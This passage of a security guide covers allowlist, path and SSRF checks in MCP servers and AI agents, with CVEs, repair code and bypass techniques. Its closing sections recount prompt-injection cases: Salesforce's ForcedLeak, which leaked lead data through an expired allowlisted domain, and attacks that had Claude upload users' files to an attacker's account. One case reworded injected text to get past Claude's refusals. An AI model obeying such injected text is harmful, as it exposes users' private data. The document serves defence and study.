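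The gap is wider for the filesystem server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the prefix flaw 7.3 under the newer formula, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) scores it 9.6, or critical, under the older one. A team that immediately patches only critical flaws would therefore patch this one immediately if it relied on GitLab's entry, but not if it relied on INCIBE's.

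Sources also disagree about which versions of the filesystem server are safe. INCIBE recommends 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. The project's advisory, Model Context Protocol's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), lists 0.6.3 as fixed in one place but recommends 0.6.4 in another. All of them accept the July 2025 release, which some write as 2025.7.1, so that is the version to install. For Apify, the sources agree on the fixed version but give different dates. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) is dated 19 May, while OSV's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) dates the formal record to 16 July, so anyone who relied on the CVE catalogue alone would have learned of the flaw about two months late.

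### Comparing domains

A sound comparison works on the host and ignores the rest of the address:

1. Parse the address, and refuse it if it has no host or uses an unexpected protocol.
2. Take the host from the result.
3. Reduce the host to its canonical form, the single standard spelling. Host names ignore capitals, so the code converts them to lower case. It also removes a final dot, which does not change the name's meaning, and converts any non-English letters to the coded form that the domain name system uses.
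4. Accept the host if it equals a permitted domain or ends with a dot followed by that domain.

In code, with helper functions for parsing and canonical form:

```python
def host_allowed(url, permitted):
    address = parse_web_address(url)
    if address is None or address.scheme != "https":
        return False
    host = canonical(address.host)
    return any(host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)
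               for domain in permitted)
```

If `papers.example` is the only permitted domain, the function gives these results:

| Address | Host in canonical form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://PAPERS.example./1234.pdf` | `papers.example` | Accepted |
| `https://files.papers.example/1234.pdf` | `files.papers.example` | Accepted |
| `https://papers.example.evil.example/` | `papers.example.evil.example` | Refused |
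| `https://evilpapers.example/` | `evilpapers.example` | Refused |

The dot in the test excludes the last address. `evilpapers.example` ends with `papers.example`, so a test for that ending alone would accept it, although anyone could have registered the name. Only the owner of `papers.example` can create names that end with `.papers.example`. A tool that doesn't need subdomains can drop the second half of the test and require an exact match, as `fetch_paper` does.

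Adding a slash to the end of each entry would have fixed Apify's check without parsing URLs. The slash ends the host name, so any address that begins with `https://docs.apify.com/` must belong to that host. The check would still refuse `https://DOCS.apify.com/`, which leads to the same site. If addresses aren't converted to a canonical form before they are compared, an allowlist refuses some legitimate ones, while a denylist lets forbidden ones through because `EVIL.example` does not match an entry for `evil.example`.

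Even a correct comparison verifies only the site's name. The name may later resolve to a different machine, and some permitted sites let outsiders collect data from visitors' requests.

### Look-alike characters

The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same on most screens, but computers store them as different characters. Anthropic warns that such look-alikes can get past domain filters and gives the example of `аmazon.com` with a Cyrillic first letter. Anyone able to register that name would have a site separate from the real `amazon.com`.

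In canonical form the false name becomes `xn--mazon-3ve.com`, which does not equal `amazon.com`, so an allowlist with the real name refuses it. A person can still mistake the false name for the real one when writing or approving an entry. If a developer copies the false name from a web page into the allowlist, the code will accept the attacker's site and refuse the real one. A user may also approve the false name in a permission request.

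Storing the list in canonical form makes such a mistake visible, because `xn--mazon-3ve.com` looks clearly different from `amazon.com`. A developer whose sites all have plain English names can also have the program reject any entry that contains other characters or begins with `xn--`. That rule would be too strict for an agent that has to read Russian or Japanese sites.

Denylists can also miss a blocked host name written with characters that software treats as equivalent. Browsers and download libraries convert full-width Latin letters, which are used in East Asian text, to ordinary letters when they prepare a host name. If a check compares the full-width spelling of `evil.example` with a denylist before this conversion, it finds no match, and the library then connects to the blocked site. The check has to perform the same conversion as the library before comparing names.

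### Two readings of one address

A tool can compare hosts correctly and still connect to the wrong one if the checking code and the downloading code find different hosts in the same string. The `@` sign is a common cause. Text before an `@` in an address can be a login user name, so the host in `https://docs.apify.com@evil.com/` is `evil.com`. Apify's check accepted this address because of how it began, without identifying the host. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, the download function may follow this form. OSV lists it beside the subdomain form without that qualification.

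Replacing `startsWith()` with a parser solves the problem only if the download function agrees with the parser. Consider this string, in which a backslash comes before the `@`:

`https://evil.example\@papers.example/`

Some parsers treat the backslash in `https://evil.example\@papers.example/` as an ordinary character, so they read everything before the `@` as a user name and `papers.example` as the host. Browsers, and libraries that follow browser rules, treat the backslash as a slash, which ends the host name at `evil.example`. If the check uses the first type of parser and the download function uses browser rules, the check approves the URL as belonging to the archive, but the tool contacts the attacker's server.

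The remedy is to parse the URL once and use the result, as `fetch_paper` does when it passes the parsed `address` to its download function instead of the original `url` string. Many libraries accept only strings and parse them again. For these, the tool can build a new string from the parts it has checked, using the canonical host and leaving out any user name. It can also refuse addresses that contain a backslash, a user name or invisible control characters, since very few links to papers need them.

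Apify's server later turned out to have a more serious address-handling flaw, CVE-2026-50143, with a severity score of 8.1, against 6.1 for the flaw in the documentation tool. CraftedSignal (2026) describes it as an injection into the authority, the part of an address that holds the host and any user name or port. The server could send an access token to a host outside Apify's control. CraftedSignal says version 0.10.8 is safe, but GitLab lists everything before 0.10.11 as vulnerable, so 0.10.11 is the safer choice.

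### Comparing paths

For a path, the equivalent of parsing is to split it into components, the names between the separators. The check then compares whole names:

| Path | Components |
|---|---|
| Permitted directory | `private`, `tmp`, `allow_dir` |
| `/private/tmp/allow_dir/notes.txt` | `private`, `tmp`, `allow_dir`, `notes.txt` |
| `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` | `private`, `tmp`, `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` |

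The check accepts the notes file because its path starts with all three components of the permitted directory. It refuses the credentials directory because that path differs in the third component.

Before this comparison, the tool has to resolve the path to the location it leads to. The component `..` stands for the parent directory, so `/private/tmp/allow_dir/../secrets` leads to `/private/tmp/secrets`, even though it begins with the allowed directory `/private/tmp/allow_dir`. Searching the text for two dots instead would also refuse a harmless file called `1.0..2.0`.

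The standard's Python development kit provides functions for both steps. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, the recommended `safe_join` function joins the model's path to a base directory, resolves the result and checks that it is still inside the base. Before joining, it refuses absolute paths, which start from the root of the disk. Otherwise Python would discard the base without warning, and joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` would give `/etc/passwd`.

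A simpler function in the same kit needs no base directory. It keeps a counter that rises by one for each ordinary name and falls by one for each `..`, and it reports an escape if the counter drops below zero. It reports an escape for `a/../../b`, where the counter goes 1, 0, −1, but not for `a/../b`, where the counter never drops below zero. However, the function checks only the text. If `a` links to a directory elsewhere, the operating system follows the link before going up, so `a/../b` can lead outside. The kit's documentation recommends `safe_join` whenever the developer knows the base directory.

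A URL that refers to a local file needs both a domain and a directory comparison. Dart's *Be more flexible about roots by comparing canonicalized paths* describes how Google's MCP server for the Dart programming language compares the URL's protocol and host first, then the canonical paths.

The same path can also be read in two ways. The repaired filesystem server adds a separator to the permitted directory before checking whether a requested path begins with it, so that the match ends at a complete directory name. But on Windows, the server refused every file on a network drive. In *Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows*, Christian-Sidak traces this to two library functions. A network path starts with two backslashes, but one function could remove a backslash, and the next then treated the path as a folder on the local C drive. Another contributor found that some network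 paths already ended in a separator, so adding one produced a double separator that no real path matched.

Those errors blocked users from their own files but did not expose anything. An error in a path check is much safer when it results in a refusal. Drive letters are a milder case of the same problem, since Windows treats `C:` and `c:` as the same drive. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began in April 2026 to treat paths that differ only in the case of the drive letter as identical.

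### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. A link inside a permitted directory can therefore lead anywhere on the disk, and comparing the link's own path with the allowlist will not reveal the target.

The authors of the filesystem server knew this. Their code resolved each link and checked the target, but CVE-2025-53109 allowed a link to an outside file through anyway. Reduced to its core, the code did this:

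```javascript
try {
    const target = await realpath(path);   // follow any links
    if (!allowed(target)) throw new Error("target is outside");
    return target;
} catch (error) {
    // meant for new files that do not exist yet
    if (!allowed(parentOf(path))) throw error;
    return path;
}
```

The second half is needed because `realpath` fails when an agent is creating a file that doesn't exist yet. The code then checks the directory that will contain the file. But a JavaScript `catch` block receives every error thrown in its `try` block, including the one this code throws to refuse a path.

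Suppose the permitted directory contains a link named `notes` that points to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as administrator:

1. The code resolves the link and gets `/etc/sudoers`.
2. This target is outside the permitted directory, so the code raises an error.
3. The `catch` block receives the error and treats `notes` as a file that does not exist yet.
4. It checks the directory that contains `notes`, which is permitted.
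5. It returns the path of the link, and the server opens `/etc/sudoers`.

In Beber's demonstration, an attacker with an ordinary account on the computer created the link, and Claude's server ran under an account with more privileges. The attacker could then read and change any file that the server's account could. Beber also used the flaw to write a file that macOS runs at login, which would let an attacker run programs as well as access files.

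OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives both the link flaw and the prefix flaw a severity score of 7.3, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives both 9.6. In a post that Intruder reproduces, Beber rated the link flaw 8.4, higher than the prefix flaw. His ranking seems right, because a link can point to any file, while the prefix flaw on its own reaches only directories with a matching name.

The obvious fix is to let the `catch` block continue only when the error means that the file does not exist, and to refuse the request on any other error. A write can still escape the permitted directory through a symbolic link to an outside file that does not exist yet. `realpath` fails with a file-not-found error, the directory containing the link passes the check, and an ordinary write follows the link and creates the outside file.

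Even a correct check leaves a gap between time of check and time of use, because another program can replace a directory on the path with a link before the server opens the file. `safe_join`'s documentation describes its link check as valid only at the moment it runs. For directories that other programs may change, the documentation recommends adding protection from the operating system when opening the file.

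### Opening a file beneath a directory

An operating system can close both gaps by checking the path while it opens the file. The simplest protection is the `O_NOFOLLOW` option, which makes the open fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. This stops an ordinary write from following `notes`. But the option does not check the directories earlier in the path, so the system still follows a link there.

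Linux has had a stronger call, `openat2`, since 2020. The program opens the permitted directory and keeps it open. For each request, it passes `openat2` that open directory, a relative path and the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option. The system follows the path one component at a time and fails as soon as a `..` or a link would lead outside the directory. If it reaches the file, it returns the open file, which the program then reads or writes.

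Because a single operation checks the path and opens the file, another program cannot redirect an approved path before the server uses it. The same call handles new files, so the server needs no separate rule for files that do not exist. In terms of the four questions about a check, the operating system now supplies the evidence when the tool acts, from the object the tool will use.

This protection works only if the program keeps using the file that `openat2` opened. If it opens the same path again with an ordinary call, the gap returns. The option also refuses any link that gives its target as an absolute path, even if the target is inside the permitted directory, so it blocks some legitimate files. It cannot detect a hard link, which is a second name for a file rather than a pointer to another path, so it will open an outside file that someone has already given a second name inside the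 directory.

Developers on systems without such a call can get much of the same protection by running the server in a sandbox or under an account that can read only the permitted directory. A mistake in the server's path check then exposes nothing outside that directory.

### Who writes the list

All of these comparisons assume that the list itself is trustworthy. Singh, in *Why urlparse() isn't a guard*, describes a fetch tool that breaks this assumption:

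```python
def fetch_tool(url, allowed_hosts):
    address = parse_web_address(url)
    if address.host not in allowed_hosts:
        return refuse("host is not on the list")
    return download(address)
```

The comparison is correct, but `allowed_hosts` is an argument of the tool, so the model supplies it. Injected text that gets the model to request `evil.example` can also get it to add `evil.example` to the list. The function then checks only whether the host the model requested is on a list the model also supplied.

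Singh works on mcp-scan, a program that searches the code of MCP servers for unsafe fetches. It accepts a host check only if the code compares the host with a collection that the developer appears to control, such as a list written out in the source. Parsing an address without comparing the host does not count. The program also rejects any list that arrives as a function's argument. This can cause false alarms, since the developer's own code might supply the argument in some programs, but a false alarm does little harm here.

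mcp-scan can also be too generous. It trusts any function named `validate_url` or `is_allowed` without looking inside. By these rules it would flag a Python version of Apify's `startsWith()` test in the middle of a fetch function, but accept the same test inside a function called `is_allowed`. Singh acknowledges the weakness and explains that rejecting developers' own validation functions produced too many false alarms.

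It is better to keep the allowlist in a configuration file than in a tool argument, because the model can then choose any address but can't extend the list through an argument. The filesystem server reads its permitted directories from a configuration file when it starts. Docker also uses a configuration file to list the permitted domains for its agents' fetch tool, and recommends such a list whenever the tool sends a password or access token with its requests.

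The agent also must not be able to edit the file. If it can write to the folder that holds its own configuration, it can add a domain or directory that will be allowed after the next restart. The person running the agent should therefore keep the file outside every directory that the agent's tools can change, and deny the account that runs those tools write access to the file.

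## Keeping fetch tools off internal networks

`fetch_paper` needs only one archive, so its developer can list the permitted host. A general fetch tool is meant to reach the whole public web, which nobody can list. Its developer instead has to block the much smaller set of addresses that the tool's server can reach but outsiders cannot. Getting a server to send requests to such addresses is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

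Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is older than AI agents, and Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) gives the breach of the bank Capital One as the standard example. Fetch tools are especially exposed because they exist to fetch addresses that someone else supplies. In an agent, the model supplies them, so an attacker may not need an account on the server, and a prompt injection on a page the agent reads can be enough.

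### What the server can reach

A fetch tool sends requests from the machine it runs on, which can usually reach several kinds of address that the public cannot:

- Loopback addresses, such as `127.0.0.1`, lead back to the same machine. Databases and administration pages often accept connections there without a password, because their developers assume that only local programs can connect.
- Private addresses, such as `10.0.0.5`, belong to other machines on the internal network.
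- The cloud metadata address, usually `169.254.169.254`, gives a rented cloud server information about itself. The response can include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account.

Microsoft's MarkItDown server converts documents to a plain-text format for agents. According to Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, the server's conversion tool accepted any address, so on an Amazon server it could fetch the metadata address and return the credentials stored there. It also accepted `file://` addresses, which point to files on the server's own disk. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that Microsoft rejected the finding, saying the behaviour was intended.

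Because the server has no login, Bishop Fox recommends accepting connections only from the same machine. That keeps strangers from calling the tool, but an agent on that machine can still call it after reading injected text.

Whether an attacker can steal credentials depends partly on the cloud provider's settings. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* ties the MarkItDown attack to servers that use the older version of Amazon's metadata service, which answers any plain request. The newer version first requires a token, and a tool that can only fetch pages cannot send the different kind of HTTP request needed to get one.

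### The ranges to refuse

The automation platform n8n has offered a check for internal addresses since version 2.12.0, though administrators have to turn it on. n8n's *Enable SSRF protection* lists the ranges it blocks:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1/128` | Loopback |
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | Private networks |
| `fc00::/7`, `fd00::/8` | Private networks in IPv6, the newer address system |
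| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Link-local addresses, including the usual metadata address |
| `192.0.2.0/24`, `198.51.100.0/24`, `203.0.113.0/24` | Set aside for examples in documentation |
| `0.0.0.0/8`, `192.0.0.0/24`, `198.18.0.0/15` | Other special purposes |

An ordinary IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and the figure after the slash gives the number of leading bits that every address in the range shares. An address *a* is in the range that starts at *r* with *k* shared bits if

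⌊*a* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋ = ⌊*r* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋.

For example, `172.16.0.0/12` runs from `172.16.0.0` to `172.31.255.255`, so it includes `172.20.0.5`. A text comparison with `172.16.` would miss that address.

Denylists are unsound for most tools, but a denylist of internal addresses is practical because those addresses mostly come from a few standard blocks. The IPv4 ranges in n8n's table cover about 1.2% of all IPv4 addresses, and no public website should be using them, so the check refuses almost nothing that a web tool needs.

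n8n's table leaves some gaps. Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is at `100.100.100.200`, which is outside the table's ranges, so an administrator running n8n there has to add it. A company may also run internal services on public addresses that only its own machines can reach, and no general list will include those. Activepieces, another automation platform, blocks every address outside the ordinary public category, according to its *Network Security*. The developer then doesn't have to remember each special range.

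For a tool with a short host list, such as `fetch_paper`, the range check backs up the host list. An attacker would have to take over the archive's domain records before `papers.example` could point to an internal machine.

### FastGPT and Activepieces

FastGPT is a platform for building AI agents. Its users can connect an agent to an MCP server by entering that server's address, and FastGPT's own server then makes the connection. The code has a function named `isInternalAddress()` that recognises internal addresses. Between March and July 2026, the project published seven flaws that involved this check:

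| Published | Flaw | What got past the check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | CVE-2026-34163 | Any address sent to the MCP tool endpoints | 4.14.9.5 |
| 10 April | CVE-2026-40100 | Private addresses, under the default settings | 4.14.10.3 |
| 8 May | CVE-2026-42345 | Other spellings of the metadata address | No version named |
| 8 May | CVE-2026-42344 | Names whose address changes after the check | No version named |
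| 8 May | CVE-2026-44284 | Addresses saved in a tool's configuration | 4.14.17 |
| 29 May | CVE-2026-44285 | Addresses of external files in a dataset preview | 4.15.0-beta1 |
| 7 July | CVE-2026-54607 | Addresses inside an imported file | 4.15.0-beta4 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-34163* (2026) explains that in the March flaw, FastGPT's endpoints for listing and running MCP tools never called the function, although other parts of FastGPT already used it. The project added the call, but NVD's *CVE-2026-44284* (2026) reports that only the endpoints for previewing and running a tool then rejected internal addresses, while those for creating and updating one still accepted them. A user with permission to manage tools could save `http://localhost:3000/mcp`, an address on FastGPT's own machine. When a workflow later used the tool, the server connected to the saved address without checking it.

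PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF* reports that FastGPT 4.14.17 checks an address before saving it and again before connecting. The second check matters more because it covers internal addresses saved before the upgrade and hostnames that have changed where they point since they were saved. The first check mainly gives the user an earlier error message.

Both checks rely on `isInternalAddress()`. OSV's *CVE-2026-40100* (2026) reports that this function blocked private addresses only if an administrator had changed the default setting, and that anyone could call the affected endpoint without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-42345* (2026) describes the same default in version 4.14.11, so the April fix may have dealt only with the missing login requirement.

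FastGPT blocked metadata addresses even with the setting off, but it compared the start of the address as text with a fixed list, so at least seven other spellings got through. An IP address is a number that can be written in many ways. `127.0.0.1` can also be written as 2130706433. Code that converts the address to its 32 bits before testing the range treats all spellings alike.

Activepieces had a simpler flaw, CVE-2026-73082, in the endpoint that tests the address of an MCP server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73082* (2026), the endpoint contacted any address it was given without checking it, so any logged-in user could make the Activepieces server contact internal services and find out which ones were reachable. The flaw has a severity score of 5.3, and version 0.82.0 fixed it.

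The current Activepieces documentation describes a filter built into the server's shared HTTP client. Every request the server makes on behalf of users and administrators goes through this client, so any new feature that uses it is checked automatically. In FastGPT, the developer of each endpoint had to remember to call the checking function, and several endpoints didn't call it or applied it to only some of the addresses.

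A shared client also covers addresses that never appear in a tool's arguments. mcp-atlassian, a popular server that connects agents to the office software Jira and Confluence, took the Jira server's address from a header in the incoming request. Bishop Fox notes that this flaw (CVE-2026-27826, severity 8.2) was outside the code for any tool, so a schema or a check inside a tool would have missed it. MCP clients are similarly exposed when they log in to a server, because they fetch several addresses that the server supplies. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, warns that a malicious server can supply internal addresses.

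### Between the check and the connection

An address check can give the right answer and still fail if the tool connects somewhere else afterwards. This can happen when a name changes its address or when a page redirects:

| Step | The name changes | The page redirects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool looks up `evil.example` and gets a public address | The tool looks up `site.example` and gets a public address |
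| 2 | The check accepts the address | The check accepts the address |
| 3 | The download library looks up `evil.example` again and gets a private address | The library connects, and the site redirects it to a private address |
| 4 | The library connects to the private address | The library follows the redirect |

In DNS rebinding, the address behind a domain name changes after a tool has checked it. The domain's owner controls which address its name server returns and how long other machines may remember the answer, so the owner can give two different answers within a second. FastGPT was vulnerable because, as OSV's *CVE-2026-42344* (2026) explains, `isInternalAddress()` looked up the name and tested the result, but the HTTP request then looked up the name again.

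Redirects are easier for an attacker to use because they don't require control of a name server. Bishop Fox cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose plugin downloader followed redirects to internal servers without checking them (CVE-2026-41297).

A downloaded file can have the same effect as a redirect if the software that reads it fetches more addresses. FastGPT can import a file that describes a web service, and such a file may refer to other files by address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54607* (2026) reports that FastGPT checked the address of the main file, then passed it to a library that fetched the referenced files without checking their addresses and included their contents in the result. A browser also fetches more addresses on every page when it loads images and runs scripts, so a browser-based fetch tool has to check each of those requests.

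According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), Apify's `get-html-skeleton` tool, which passes addresses to a browser, checked only that the initial address was a well-formed web URL, so it accepted loopback, private and metadata addresses.

### Repairing the fetch

To close the gap, the tool has to connect to the same address that it tested. The steps run in this order:

1. Parse the address and take the host from the result, as a domain allowlist does.
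2. Look up the host once and keep all the IP addresses returned.
3. Test every one of them against the blocked ranges, and refuse the request if any is internal.
4. Connect to one of the tested IP addresses, without another lookup.
5. If the response is a redirect, start again from step 1 with the new address.

```python
def fetch_page(url, redirects_left=5):
    address = parse_web_address(url)
    if address is None:
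        return refuse("url must be a web address")
    ips = look_up(address.host)                       # one lookup
    if not ips or any(is_internal(ip) for ip in ips):
        return refuse("address is not on the public web")
    response = download(address, connect_to=ips[0],   # no second lookup
                        follow_redirects=False)
    if response.is_redirect:
        if redirects_left == 0:
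            return refuse("too many redirects")
        return fetch_page(response.new_address, redirects_left - 1)
    return response.body
```

Step 3 covers every address because a hostname can have several. If one is public and another private, a library may try the private one when the public one doesn't respond. This code connects only to the address it chose, so it could safely ignore the private one, but refusing the whole request is simpler and rarely blocks a public site, since few of them list private addresses.

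The download function in step 4 still needs the original host name. The remote server uses it to select the right site, and the tool uses it to check the server's certificate over HTTPS. Replacing the name in the URL with an IP address would break both. Many libraries let a developer supply the lookup function or inspect the connection instead. Activepieces, for example, replaces the lookup and connection functions of Node, which runs its JavaScript, so the test applies to the addresses the program is about to use.

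Requiring HTTPS gives some extra protection. If `evil.example` starts resolving to an internal machine, that machine normally has no valid certificate for the name, so the tool ends the connection before sending the request. The tool has still contacted the machine, and the failure may reveal that it exists. The protection doesn't work if the tool ignores certificate errors or follows a redirect to an HTTP URL.

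Some agents legitimately use internal services, and the exceptions made for them also need care. n8n lets administrators exempt host names from the check, but an exempt name can resolve to any address, even the metadata service's. Its documentation therefore advises exempting only names in domains the organisation controls. Activepieces exempts IP addresses rather than names, but it uses one list for both its server and the code in users' workflows, so an administrator who lets the server reach the password store also lets that code reach it.

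### Firewalls and proxies

A check in a tool's code protects only the requests that pass through that check. The Activepieces documentation calls its guard for user code a best-effort measure and lists several ways malicious code can avoid it, such as starting another program. It recommends a firewall or outgoing gateway as the real boundary. n8n also describes network controls as the primary defence and its own check as an addition.

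A firewall enforces the rule on every connection, whichever endpoint, library or program opened it. If a firewall had blocked the route, the endpoints that FastGPT's developers overlooked could not have reached another internal service's database. DNS rebinding doesn't get around a firewall either, because the firewall checks the address of the actual connection and doesn't need to look up a name.

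A firewall elsewhere on the network cannot block loopback traffic, because that traffic never leaves the machine. On Amazon's cloud, the security groups that filter a server's ordinary traffic do not filter requests to the metadata service, so the developer has to block the service's address on the machine itself or turn the service off.

The application itself may also need the internal network. FastGPT, for example, stores its data in MongoDB and Redis databases and would stop working if a rule cut the whole application off from them. The developer can instead run the fetch tool in a separate container that has no route to the internal network, so that the tool cannot reach internal services even if its own check fails.

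An outgoing proxy, a server that makes requests for the tool, can look up the name, test the address and make the connection in one place. It can also log requests from all the organisation's tools. The proxy has to test the address itself, because if the tool does the test and the proxy looks up the name again, the second lookup could return a different, untested address. The firewall should also block connections that bypass the proxy.

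### A draft at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone can submit a draft to it. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, proposes rules against SSRF that closely match the steps above:

- A server that accepts web addresses must test the resolved IP address, and must do so when it connects rather than when it parses the address.
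- It should block private, loopback, link-local and other non-routable ranges.
- It should not follow redirects by default. If it does, it must test each new destination in the same way.
- The operating system or container should restrict outgoing traffic, whatever the application checks.

These rules are a proposal by a single author, Syed. The IETF's page lists the June 2026 version as an individual draft with no working group behind it. The draft is meant to inform rather than to become a standard, and that version expires on 3 December 2026.

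The MCP specification already requires servers to validate all tool inputs, so Syed overstates the case for the rules by arguing that the specification contains no binding security requirements. However, the draft adds a more specific instruction to developers, which is to test the address at the moment of connection.

Syed also wrote a scanner, mcp-safeguard, which sends a server three requests: one to a harmless outside host, one that redirects to a restricted address and one directly to the metadata address. None of them checks for a hostname whose address changes, so a server with FastGPT's rebinding flaw could pass. Syed has tried the scanner only on servers built for testing and makes no claim about its accuracy on real ones.

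### How many servers have the flaw

The most widely repeated figure comes from the security company BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF, according to OpenClaw AI. The word "potentially" suggests that a scanner flagged these servers and nobody confirmed each one. Security Horror, which describes the servers as publicly exposed, omits that word from its headline and says that 36.7% of MCP servers have SSRF. A Bishop Fox heading about SSRF across 2,500 servers probably refers to the same result, since 36.7% of 7,000 is about 2,570.

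*MCP-38* repeats an industry estimate of up to 30%. The figure may come from the March 2025 analysis that Beretta, Carlock and Pease cite, which gives the same percentage.

Flaws flagged by language models often turn out to be false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used language models to search the code of about 19,000 MCP servers for vulnerabilities of all kinds. The first model reported 17,558, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers then had another model examine a random sample of 2,287 of these. It kept 438, which the researchers reviewed by hand, and only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) was not among the three most common types, and the third accounted for 19%, so at most 18 of the 93 were SSRF.

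The study's estimate for all the servers is less reliable. Oliveira and Fiser get about 770 exploitable flaws by applying the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories, but 4.1% is a share of reported flaws. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that the last model rejected.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers rather than code. He gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, and confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026. Active tests on 414 of them found 68 reportable flaws of all kinds. Even if all 68 were SSRF flaws on different servers, they would affect only 16% of the servers tested, less than half of BlueRock's figure. But the two samples differ, and outside tests can miss flaws.

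One of Padilla's findings also shows how hard it can be to confirm SSRF from outside. A server took 11.9 seconds to respond when he gave it the metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests the server tried to connect, but not that it received any credentials. The server population also changes quickly, with 41.6% of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in his third round gone three days later.

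## Allowed destinations that outsiders can use

A tool can compare host names correctly, connect to the address it tested and still send private data to an outsider who owns a host on the allowlist or has an account on one. Salesforce and Anthropic both had this problem in 2025. In both cases, the code matched hosts as intended, unlike the `startsWith()` tests in Claude Code and Apify's server.

### An expired domain at Salesforce

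Companies keep customer records in Salesforce, and its Agentforce platform adds AI agents that can read those records. Many companies put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, and whatever a visitor types there becomes a new record, called a lead.

Noma Security found that a visitor could put a prompt injection in the form's description field. The Hacker News reports that when an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent also followed the visitor's instructions. It looked up data on other leads and put that data in the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, the image's server received the data. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.4.

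Salesforce already had a defence against such images, a content security policy (CSP), which tells the browser the sources from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. Willison (2025) explains that the policy permitted every subdomain of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain, for as little as $5 according to The Hacker News, and the leads' data appeared in their server's logs.

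ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* gives the main dates, and Salesforce's *Security Advisories* adds the two in August:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Noma reports the flaw |
| 31 July | Salesforce acknowledges the report |
| 14 and 25 August | Salesforce makes agents ask a person to confirm certain actions |
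| 8 September | Salesforce begins enforcing Trusted URLs on agents' output |
| 25 September | Noma publishes its findings |

The August changes cover actions such as resetting a password or cancelling an order, so they would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only had to write an answer.

Salesforce also took back the expired domain. Nudge Security dates that step to 8 September, six weeks after the report, while Willison says only that Salesforce corrected the policy before it added Trusted URLs. Anyone could have registered the domain before Noma bought it. If Noma then held it until Salesforce took it back, the delay was less dangerous because nobody else could register it during that time.

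### The browser's check and the output check

Trusted URLs enforcement checks the agent's answer before the browser displays it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce's web app replaces every URL not on the trusted list with `[URL_REDACTED]`.

| | Content security policy | Trusted URLs enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The source of each image, script or frame the page tries to load | Every address in the agent's answer |
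| Where it runs | The user's browser | Salesforce's software |
| What a refusal does | The browser sends no request | The marker replaces the address |
| Links a user has to click | Not covered | Covered |

The output check therefore also blocks a phishing link, which a content security policy does not block. But like the policy, it relies on an allowlist, so ForcedLeak would have passed both checks if an administrator had listed the expired domain as trusted.

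Each Salesforce customer now has to maintain an allowlist for its agents. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every external domain their agents use, or risk disrupting their service. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives `https://docs.google.com` as an example entry. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that this host also serves Google Forms. An attacker can create a form there and read what other people submit.

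Administrators can reduce this risk on the same settings page by allowing an address in text but blocking the browser from loading images from it. An agent could then show a link to a Google document, and no data would be sent until someone clicked it. Neither control covers data that an agent sends through tool calls, for which PromptArmor recommends other defences, such as human approval.

### Anthropic's API on Claude's allowlist

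Claude's chat app can run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's machines. By default, a setting called "Package managers only" limits that code to a short list of hosts. Package managers are services that programs download software components from.

In October 2025, Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that the first host on the sandbox's allowlist was `api.anthropic.com`. Every customer of Anthropic's API uses this host, and the API key in each request determines which account the request belongs to. Rehberger showed that injected text could supply an attacker's key and have Claude upload a user's past conversation to the attacker's account through the Files API, which stores documents for later use. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

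Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, describes the same channel in research for Oasis Security. He first considered having Claude send the stolen text as an ordinary prompt using the attacker's key, but Anthropic does not let account owners read the prompts sent with their keys. The Files API does let them read the contents of uploaded files. Whether data leaked therefore depended on the operation, even with the same host and key.

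Claude often refused Rehberger's injected text because an API key in plain view looked suspicious, but he found a wording that worked. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows the same channel in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's own files, two days after Cowork's release in January 2026. The main demonstration used the small model Claude Haiku, but a second test succeeded with Opus 4.5, which resists injections better.

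### Anthropic's response

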